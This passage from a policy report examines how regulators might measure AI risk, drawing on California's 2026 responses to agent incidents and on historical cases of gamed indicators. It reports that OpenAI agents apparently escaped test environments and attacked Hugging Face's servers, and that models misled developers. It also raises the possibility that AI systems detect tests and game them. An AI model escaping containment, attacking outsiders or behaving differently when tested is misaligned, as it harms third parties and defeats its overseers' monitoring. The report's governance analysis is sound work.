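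But California had also acted on capability evidence before the incidents. After the 2024 veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) to advise on rules for advanced models. The report relied heavily on what models could do in tests, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. One OpenAI model had reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists on an evaluation, and other models had misled their developers in ways that were harmless at the time. SB 53 followed within months, though it was also a political compromise after the veto.

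Newsom has also responded to a forecast about jobs. EIN Presswire's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* describes a 2026 order on job losses that AI might cause. The order commissions a report on early warning signals and a dashboard of AI's effects across the economy, and it adds business feedback on technology to the state's monthly jobs report.

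Capability evidence may have been enough to prompt a disclosure law and research into warning signs, while it took incidents to make officials consider shutdown powers. That would fit Kingdon's account well. But this interpretation rests on one state and one governor, and other influences came in the same months.

| Official step in 2026 | Other events shortly before it |
|---|---|
| Lawmakers' letter, 4 September | A July statement by AI company employees |
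| Governor's order, 18 September | A researcher's resignation from Anthropic; a call for a slowdown by its chief executive |
| Attorney general's suit, 16 November | New OpenAI disclosures in October; the midterm elections |
| Recommendations, 18 November | The midterm elections; the suit against OpenAI |

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Its main concern was a trend, the approaching automation of AI research. In September, a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and several industry leaders endorsed the call. That would have made new rules politically easier for Newsom, whatever he thought of the incidents.

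Elections may also have affected what the recommendations contained and how Newsom promoted them. Wiener was running for Congress, and CalMatters describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028. The elections don't explain the mid-November release, because the September order had already set that deadline.

Officials' explanations don't settle whether incidents or capability trends prompted them to act. A governor who has worried about capability trends for a year will still mention the break-in, because it is easier to explain to the public. In November, the Governor of California gives both reasons, citing dozens of incidents and growing concern about AI that builds AI.

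Incidents and capability are also hard to separate because an incident can be evidence of capability. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown vulnerability on their way into Hugging Face's servers, so officials learned from the attack what the models could do as well as what had gone wrong. Dated drafts and internal memos showing when officials began work on each proposal would be better evidence. The contrast with Washington does support the narrower conclusion that incidents alone don't determine the response, because two governments learned of the same attack and one began to plan mandatory oversight while the other settled for voluntary promises.

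### How much evidence should come before rules

The slow response may have been a mistake or sensible caution, depending on whether officials should act early or wait for firmer evidence, a choice known as the evidence dilemma.

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy worry more about acting too early. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that "highly committal" policy, meaning rules that are costly or hard to reverse, should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. Some supporters also want proof of *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a search engine already gives an attacker the same instructions, restricting a chatbot achieves little. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom likewise called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

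Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is a biased sample because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers learned little from it.

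Evidence also accumulates fastest where measurement is easy. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias in how it describes different groups is harder to detect and can survive training that removes the open kind. Effects on society are even harder to study in a laboratory. A test also may not measure what its name suggests. Casper and colleagues cite a review by Ren and others (2024), which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

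A good record can also mislead when the danger is new. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes were part of the reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, though a call for better evidence can be right even when it suits an industry.

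They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. Many supporters of evidence-based policy also want such rules, which narrows the dispute considerably. Bommasani was a lead writer of the 2025 California report, which counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. It also favours more disclosure, outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful events. SB 53 followed this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as meant to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policy.

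But a law that produces evidence can still have blind spots. SB 53 requires reports mainly when people die or are injured or when a catastrophic risk materialises, so it can miss a break-in that hurts nobody. If the state had judged the danger only by the required reports, it could have mistaken a year of near misses for a quiet year.

The two sides still disagree about restrictions. A shutdown power or a cap on automated AI research is a major commitment, and the incidents of 2026 don't clearly meet a high standard of evidence for either. They show that agents can leave a test environment and attack outsiders, but give little idea of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be irreversible may accept weaker evidence than someone who mainly fears that a bad rule would become permanent.

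Triggers could make this disagreement easier to resolve. In 2024, Bommasani and his co-authors set milestones that included a plan matching policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues call the milestones too vague to be workable. Triggers would make the plan precise, because both sides would have to say in advance which result would justify which restriction.

### What regulators need that voters don't

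Regulators need a legal definition of a term like "escaped" because a company can challenge their decisions in court. Voters can react to news that an AI system "escaped" without knowing precisely what the word covers. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework* reports that when Newsom signed the September order, he said "kill switch" means many things depending on whom one asks. The term could mean that a company stops offering a model to customers, or that it halts every copy, including those in its own laboratories.

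Counts of violations and incidents also depend on how those terms are defined. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, and IBTimes UK reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack over two and a half days. Whether that counts as one violation, 700 or some other number matters far more to a court than to a newspaper reader. An official incident count would also need a rule for deciding how many incidents to record in such a case.

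Regulators also need figures they can compare across companies. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". That figure comes from what OpenAI told his office, so it can't show whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more than its rivals' agents do. OpenAI may have run more tests, searched harder or disclosed more of what it found. If a regulator penalises the company with the highest count, the others have a reason to search less.

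Shared standards would help only if the people who apply them are independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that work with them. Under the November recommendations, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to evaluations itself, so that companies no longer choose their own.

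Finally, a regulator needs access to the records behind a published figure. Voters have to take the figure largely on trust, but an official who may shut down a model must be able to trace it back to test logs. Bonta's office says the full scale of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The November recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would give officials another way to learn what the records contain.

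Faster reporting can't replace this access. California currently gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. If the limit were 48 hours from discovery, incidents the company had overlooked would still go unreported. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents before the Hugging Face attack. If so, only someone else with access to the logs could have raised the alarm earlier.

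## How indicators are gamed, and what has prevented it

Gaming is hard to detect in a published figure without access to the original records. Most AI indicators are too new to show how gaming develops over the years, but governments have long published figures on pollution, hospitals and cars that someone had a reason to distort. In several cases, researchers used a second source of data to estimate the size of the distortion.

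### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant divide failures under Goodhart's law into four kinds. Each involves a *proxy*, which people measure, and a goal, which they care about. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) of choosing a basketball team by height alone can be extended to all four kinds.

*Regressional* failure happens because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. The tallest candidates will usually be good basketball players, but not as good as their height suggests, because height is only part of what makes a good player. *Extremal* failure happens when pressure pushes the proxy beyond the range where the correlation holds. A man who is nearly nine feet tall probably has a growth disorder and may struggle to run.

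In *causal* failure, the proxy and the goal tend to go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Thick-soled shoes make a basketball player taller without making him better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a language model. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic scoring system may learn to reward length. A model trained to score well then writes longer answers that are no better. *Adversarial* failure happens when someone manipulates the proxy, as when a player trying out for a team lies about his height.

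A coach can allow for regressional failure by expecting a little less of the tallest candidates. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, according to *Embedded Agency*, because the relationship between the indicator and the goal changes sharply outside the familiar range. Both can happen without bad faith, whereas gaming is adversarial. People who game an indicator often exploit a causal gap by raising the indicator without improving what it is meant to track, as a candidate does by wearing thick soles. Usually a person or an organisation does the gaming, but an AI system that recognises when it is in a test could also do it.

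### What people do to a number

Suppose a hospital has to treat 90% of its emergency patients within four hours. It could *redefine what it counts*, for example by starting the clock when patients come through the door instead of when their ambulance arrives. It could *move cases across the threshold* by logging a wait of four hours and five minutes as just under four hours. It could *misreport* by entering times that nobody measured. It could *perform only when tested* by putting extra doctors on duty during the week of the count. If it could choose *what to publish*, it could leave out its slowest department.

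People may also hold a number down on purpose. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a factory director who far exceeded the plan faced a harder target the next year. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this history as a warning to England, where the government had begun to run its health service by targets.

### English hospital and ambulance targets

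From 2001 the Department of Health gave each organisation in the English National Health Service (NHS) an annual star rating, which condensed about 50 kinds of target into one score. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal.

Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After this target began to count towards the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

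Inspectors then found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In uncorrected records, the number of responses fell gradually from one minute to the next. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. Services also defined "life-threatening" differently, applying it to anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls.

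Doctors reported that hospital managers also brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the count. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients said so in an independent survey. Patients may have misjudged their waits, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

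The targets also harmed people whose care nobody was measuring. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards it. Twenty-five patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and that is probably an underestimate.

Even so, some of the improvement was probably real. The share of emergency patients who said in the survey that they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% to 77% in two years. In March 2003, almost no patients on waiting lists in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with between 10% and 22% in the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, has "no doubt" that the approach worked on waiting times. Bevan and Hood are less sure how much of the gain was genuine,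 because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures.

### Chinese cities and the blue-sky day

China counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if a city's air pollution index was 100 or lower. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, reports that from 2003 a city needed 80% blue-sky days in a year to qualify for a national award, and that the government raised this to 85% in 2007. The number of blue-sky days also affected officials' chances of promotion, yet the cities measured and reported their own pollution.

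The central government had already made compliance easier in 2000, when traffic was growing and cities were missing the standards, by no longer counting nitrogen oxides as a group and by relaxing the limits for nitrogen dioxide and ozone. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) looked for a different kind of gaming in confidential daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. They concentrated on PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across, because it accounted for about 74% of the days that exceeded the limit.

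Their test relies on the fact that no city fully controls its air pollution. Wind and weather move it up and down, so days just above the limit should be about as common as days just below it. A city that shuts factories near the end of the year to meet its target will have more days below the limit, but it can't control pollution precisely enough to make the number of days drop abruptly at the limit. Ghanem and Zhang found such a drop in about half the cities, compared with the roughly one in 20 expected by chance alone. They found no similar evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom prevented a day from counting as a blue-sky day.

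Ghanem and Zhang stress that this evidence is suggestive. The test also catches only some kinds of gaming. For example, a city that subtracted a fixed amount from every reading would pass it.

A later change in the monitoring system gave a better idea of the total. Previously, local officials collected the readings and passed them on without outside checks. They could leave out very polluted hours, partly because a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of data. From 2012, the central government connected stations to a network that sent it readings in real time. The instruments and method for PM10 stayed the same, so any sudden change in the figures was unlikely to come from the equipment.

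Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 air-quality stations in 123 Chinese cities just before and just after the stations switched to automated monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become worse. Of the 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates, 33 had a statistically clear increase.

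Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of gaming in richer cities, but Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer ones. Both may be right, because Ghanem and Zhang's test detects changes only around the limit, while the later test detects them at any level of pollution.

The false figures probably affected how people protected themselves. Online searches for anti-haze face masks roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%. Publicity about the new network may have caused some of these increases.

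### The US Toxics Release Inventory

American factories must report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which first came out in 1989. The inventory doesn't limit emissions, so any pressure it puts on companies comes from people who read it.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about a company's pollution if it reported high figures to the US Toxics Release Inventory. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the data were first released. An annual table can therefore affect companies without a headline number or a trigger, but that effect also gives them a reason to report less.

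Reported emissions later fell substantially. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with air concentrations measured by EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the measurements. It also checked the reports against *Benford's law*, a pattern in the first digits of many natural sets of numbers. About 30% of the numbers in such a set begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, whereas people who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the pattern.

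The digit test can show that figures are inaccurate but not that anyone lied, since factories may estimate their releases and careless rounding can also disturb the pattern. Reports across the whole inventory seem to fit Benford's law, so the problem may be limited to particular chemicals. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* that the lead figures became more accurate, which they treat as a puzzle.

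### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

To approve a car for sale in the United States, regulators relied on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, which carmakers knew. In a September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software kept emissions low during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

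Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reports their road tests of three diesels. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory. On the road, one exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the standard was achievable.

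The cars behaved differently in the laboratory than everywhere else, so nobody had to falsify a reading. An auditor who checked the laboratory's records would have found accurate measurements.

### Doing Business and gaming by the publisher

In the other cases, the party being measured had the strongest motive to distort the number. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows that the publisher can also have a motive to do so. The report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and many governments wanted a higher rank.

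The World Bank suspended its Doing Business report in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank hired to investigate, reported in 2021 that a draft of the 2018 edition had ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The bank was then asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. Under pressure from senior managers, staff looked for data they could change and raised China's scores for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, which returned it to 78th place.

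The bank abandoned the ranking in September 2021, on the day it published the investigation. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the bank's chief executive when staff prepared the 2018 edition, disputed the findings about her. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the allegations and kept her in the post.

Staff changed the data after collecting it, so better sensors would not have prevented the manipulation. An outsider who could recalculate the ranking from the original answers would have had a better chance of noticing, and so would a statistical office whose managers wanted nothing from the governments it ranked.

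### Sensors outside the reporter's control

China's new monitoring network is the best evidence that it helps to stop those who report pollution from also measuring it. After the network was introduced, Greenstone and colleagues found a jump in reported pollution and no sign of readings bunching around the air-quality limits.

Even a few independent sensors can be useful. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles, and four consulates later did the same. Their readings were typically higher than the official ones and led people to doubt the official data. Respiratory Therapy's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* reports a later analysis that found statistically significant differences between the US and official monitors in five cities.

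A national network costs much more. The Chinese government expected to spend over 2 billion yuan, roughly $300 million at the time, mostly on equipment for pollutants it had not measured before. After the switch, the official figures were also no longer comparable with earlier ones, and anyone who compared them would have concluded that the air had got much worse. Greenstone and colleagues used satellite and weather data to estimate what the old readings should have been, and their corrected average was 29% higher than the reported one. An agency could avoid some of this problem by publishing the old and new measurements side by side for a year. But in China, 49 of the 123 cities published no PM10 readings for more than two months before they switched.

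People can also tamper with the sensor. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that five environmental officials in Xi'an were arrested for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality monitors. Similarly, a frontier AI developer could send its logs straight to a regulator but still decide what its systems record. People may also respond to monitoring by gaming something else. *E vs G*, a 2025 paper on Chinese companies, links automatic air monitoring to earnings manipulation.

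### Random audits

Checking a random sample costs less than measuring everything, and nobody knows in advance which records the auditors will examine. In 2002 England's Audit Commission spot-checked 41 NHS organisations. It found reporting errors at 19 and evidence that three had deliberately misreported waiting lists.

Those checks uncovered gaming but don't show that audits deter it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a random sample of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they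 audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so the effect of the random checks alone is hard to isolate. The result still supports California's idea of assigning auditors to AI companies.

Visits also give staff a chance to tell inspectors things that a check of paperwork might miss. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from a member of staff.

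However, audits happen only if someone wants them. As Goodhart pointed out, an authority wants to see its own target met, and Bevan and Hood suspect that this is one reason nobody systematically checked the NHS data. Audits of records also miss cheating like Volkswagen's, where the records are correct.

### Several measures that are costly to move together

Adding more measures doesn't by itself prevent gaming. The star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, and managers still gamed them, partly because the organisations being assessed supplied much of the data. Comparing the data with measures from unrelated sources worked better. An English hospital could alter the waiting times it reported but not its patients' survey answers, and a Chinese city could not falsify satellite measurements of its pollution.

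When such measures disagree, someone has to work out why. A factory may have cut its emissions even though the nearest monitor shows no improvement, because the monitor also picks up pollution from other sources. Several measures are also harder for voters to follow than a single number, but combining them into one score can hide the disagreement. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care.

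### Undisclosed test conditions

Volkswagen's software depended on a predictable test. If regulators had sometimes measured cars on ordinary roads at times the company couldn't foresee, the software couldn't have detected that a car was being tested.

People who know an indicator's threshold can game it by staying below it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on old death records would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing when he had reason to think he was under suspicion, so Bevan and Hood think he would have kept below any threshold he knew about.

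This creates a problem for triggers, whose values a regulator will usually have to publish. Bevan and Hood suggest keeping only part of the process secret, and only for a while. For example, drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Similarly, a regulator could withhold the date and questions of a test until the results are in, but publish the rules for choosing tests and the trigger itself, so that voters still have a round number to watch.

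Changing the conditions makes results harder to compare. If this year's questions are easier than last year's, scores go up even if the systems tested are no better. Road tests have a similar weakness because traffic and weather vary. When the European Union introduced them for new car models in 2017, it initially let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because measurements on the road are less precise. Secret questions also cost money to replace once they leak, and a company that fails a test it can't inspect can reasonably object.

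### Penalties for false reports

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. After the arrests in Xi'an, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with pollution monitors a crime. In the first five years of the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA carried out over 3,200 inspections and fined 683 factories for failing to report.

There is little evidence on how much such penalties deter. Volkswagen cheated although the software was already illegal, presumably expecting not to be caught. The EPA's fines were for missing reports, which are easier to prove than false ones. When Minnesota looked for factories that had not reported, it found many, but they tended to be small polluters and added little to the totals.

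Penalties can also backfire if they punish bad results as heavily as false ones. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital, twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and then suspended the operations itself. Bevan and Hood argue that target systems gradually drive out such honesty, as managers learn that those who game the figures do better. To keep AI companies reporting their incidents, a regulator would have to leave them far worse off for concealing an incident than for disclosing it.

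## How to test a candidate indicator

A regulator can find many of an indicator's weaknesses before anyone relies on it. For example, English hospitals could alter their recorded waiting times because their own staff kept the records, and anyone who had asked who kept them could have foreseen the problem.

Public-health agencies already evaluate their monitoring systems by asking such questions. Guidelines from the CDC, the American public-health agency, list nine attributes of a disease-tracking system, such as simplicity and timeliness, and suggest ways to measure each. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades arrangements for governing AI from S down to D by which listed conditions they meet. One condition is whether an official channel for reporting AI incidents exists, which two assessors can agree on even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

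### The scoring sheet

The sheet below is this reference's own tool, and its cut-offs are judgements that someone with a different purpose might reasonably change.

| Property | What to find out | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Can strangers restate the figure? Is its unit familiar? Do news outlets cover its release? | Yes to all three | Yes to one or two | No to all three |
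| Timeliness | How long after an event does the figure that includes it come out? | Up to three months | Three months to a year | More than a year |
| Resistance to gaming | Who produces the figure? What would it cost to move it without changing the risk? Who could catch that? | A body with no stake in the result produces it, or a separate source would expose gaming | An interested party produces it, but outsiders can audit the records | An interested party can move it cheaply and no outsider could tell |
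| Validity | Does the figure rise and fall with the risk? What else could move it? | It has followed the risk in known cases, and other causes of change are small or measured | The link is plausible, but other causes could explain much of a change | It could easily fall while the risk rises |
| Power to show change | If the risk doubled, how likely is the next figure to set off an alarm? | At least 80% | 50% to 80% | Under 50% |

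The last row assumes an alarm that goes off falsely no more than about 5% of the time.

Different uses require different strengths, so adding up the grades would be a mistake. Salience matters most for an indicator meant to draw public attention, and resistance to gaming matters most for a trigger. Poor validity should rule an indicator out for any use.

### Measuring salience with an experiment

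Researchers can test whether the public understands an indicator with a survey experiment. They would recruit a few thousand adults, show each one a randomly chosen version of the same finding, and ask some unrelated questions. Then they would ask participants to restate the finding in their own words, and ask again a week later. Because researchers assign the versions at random, a clear difference between groups in the share who restate the finding correctly probably comes from the wording. With 500 people per version, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about six percentage points.

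People can repeat a number without understanding it, so the experiment also needs questions that test understanding. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (2023) describes experiments on whether people can recall published numbers, make estimates and detect errors. For an AI indicator, researchers could show some participants the true figure and others a figure ten times too high. If both groups find their figure equally believable, the number means little to them.

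Earlier research also suggests how to write better versions. Rounding a number makes it easier to remember, and dividing a large government figure by the population makes it easier to understand. Comparisons with familiar things also help. *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?* (2016), for example, describes $131 million as roughly the cost of employing everyone in Texas over a lunch period.

A familiar unit can mislead, however. Suppose AI agents escape from their sandboxes 0.42 times per million hours of running time. Few people would remember that figure. "One escape for every 270 years of running time" means the same and is easier to remember, but it makes escapes sound extremely rare. A million agents running at once accumulate 270 years of running time in less than two and a half hours, so there would be about ten escapes a day. The researchers should therefore ask participants how many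 escapes they would expect in a week, as well as whether they remember the figure.

Researchers can test whether journalists will cover an indicator by counting the news outlets that report each release. It is best to leave out the first release, which may get extra coverage because it is new. An experiment can't replace this count, because its participants have to read what researchers give them.

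### Breaking lag into parts

The lag between an event and the publication of a figure that includes it has three parts:

**Lag = time to detection + time to disclosure + time to publication**

Suppose an agent leaves its test environment on 3 March. The company finds the escape in its logs 30 days later, on 2 April, and tells the regulator 15 days after that, on 17 April. The regulator includes the escape in its quarterly figures on 1 June, another 45 days later, so the total lag is 90 days.

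Separating the parts of the delay shows which reforms would shorten each one. If the law gave the company two days to report instead of 15, the regulator would find out 13 days sooner, but the public would still wait until 1 June. Publishing figures monthly could shorten the public's wait. Only better monitoring would shorten the 30 days in which nobody knew about the escape.

Legal deadlines mostly cover the middle part. The EU's AI Act allows two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the type of harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). There is no such limit on the time to publication. Neither the EU's law nor California's requires anyone to make these reports public, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

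Health agencies use a similar breakdown, called 7-1-7, for disease outbreaks. The target is to detect an outbreak within seven days after it emerges, notify the responsible authority within one more day and complete the first response within another seven. The World Health Organization has adopted it as an outcome indicator for 2025–2028, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

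Results from Thailand show why it is useful to measure detection and notification separately. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events there between January 2024 and June 2025. For dangerous communicable diseases, officials met the notification target 95% of the time but the detection target only 71% of the time, so a stricter notification deadline for those diseases would have achieved little.

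Typical lags can hide very slow cases. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, which covers 41 events in five countries, the median time to detection was six days but the longest was 157. These figures include only events that someone eventually found. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaving AI agents, reports that a dataset from the research lab Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025, two months before any incident that developers had disclosed.

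The acceptable lag depends on how fast the danger develops. The CDC cites a study of shigellosis, a bowel infection, in which health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began. That was too slow, because anyone the patient infected could by then have infected others. An AI figure more than a year late mostly describes models that companies have since replaced, so it gets a poor grade.

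### Finding the cheapest way to cheat

An assessor can grade an indicator's resistance to gaming by writing down the easiest way to improve the figure without making anyone safer. A company that reports its own incidents can easily lower the count by searching its logs less often. It would be much harder for the company to lower the number of operations that hospitals cancel after AI-assisted attacks, because the hospitals keep those records.

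How hard an indicator is to game matters only relative to what a company would gain by gaming it, so the same indicator can deserve a good grade when it is merely published and a poor one when it triggers action.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may also game the definitions that decide which rules apply to them. An assessor should therefore test an indicator's definitions on borderline cases. For example, an agent with permission to use a web browser might use it to message a stranger. Whoever decides whether that is a loss-of-control incident can change the count without falsifying a record.

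Finally, the assessor should name the person who could catch cheating and the evidence that person would use. "An auditor" is too vague, because an auditor who reads only the final report can't find an incident in logs that nobody searched. In the Chinese air pollution and English hospital cases, data that the reporting organisation didn't control exposed the gaming. Before adopting an indicator, a regulator could also hire a team to try to game it on last year's data.

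### What a published count is made of

A count of incidents can mislead even if nobody is trying to game it, because it depends on three things:

**Reported count = true events × detection rate × disclosure rate**

The detection rate is the share of events that someone notices, and the disclosure rate is the share of those noticed events that someone discloses. The table shows how a hypothetical count changes with the two rates.

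| Situation | True events | Detection rate | Disclosure rate | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| Events double and disclosure halves | 200 | 50% | 30% | 30 |
| Detection improves | 100 | 80% | 60% | 48 |
| Events fall and detection improves | 75 | 80% | 60% | 36 |

When the true number of incidents doubles while disclosure falls from 60% to 30%, the published count stays the same. When detection improves, the count rises even if the systems have not become more dangerous. In the last row, the count rises by a fifth although the true number of incidents falls by a quarter.

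Better detection can raise a disease count even when the disease has not become more common. In 1983, health officials in Kentucky began asking for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them, and according to the CDC they found nine more cases than they otherwise would have.

AI companies could get much better at detecting incidents. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. If OpenAI monitored every sample, it might detect up to five times as many incidents of the same kind. Automated monitors also miss things that people notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

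A low detection rate matters less if it stays the same. If a company always detects half of its incidents and reports 60% of those, the published count is 30% of the true number and doubles when incidents double. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods instead of trying to establish the true total. But according to the CDC, heightened awareness can change how many cases a system detects. After a widely reported event like the Hugging Face attack, companies and journalists probably look harder for similar ones, so a higher count in the following months would be weak evidence of greater danger.

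The two rates also combine several smaller steps. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident reaches a public database only if someone detects it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If 80% of incidents got through each of these six steps, only 26% would reach the database.

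A regulator can estimate the detection rate by comparing two independent searches, a method called *capture–recapture*. Suppose a company's monitors find 50 incidents in a set of logs, and auditors who search the same logs separately find 40, including 20 that the monitors also found. The monitors found half of the auditors' incidents, so they probably found about half of all incidents, or about 50 out of 100. The estimated total is too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious incidents.

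The number of true events depends on how much people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when Americans sought support about it. Such responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations on the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such a response fell from 60% to about a third.

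Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, rose from two to 12. The estimated harm grew by about two thirds, and conversations became safer on average. These estimates are rough, partly because they extend OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. Someone who looked only at the database would have thought that the problem had grown sixfold. It is useful to track both the total harm, which shows how many people need help, and the rate per conversation, which shows whether safeguards are improving.

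Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches 1,901 AI incidents with what companies tell investors about their risks, warns that databases based on news coverage over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. A company may have a high count because its systems are dangerous, because many people use them or because journalists often write about it.

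### When events are rare

Counts also vary by chance, which matters most when events are rare. The *Poisson distribution* gives the probability of each count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ per quarter, the probability of exactly k events in a quarter is λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

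A regulator can use this formula to choose the count that should trigger an alarm. The table shows how well different alarms would work.

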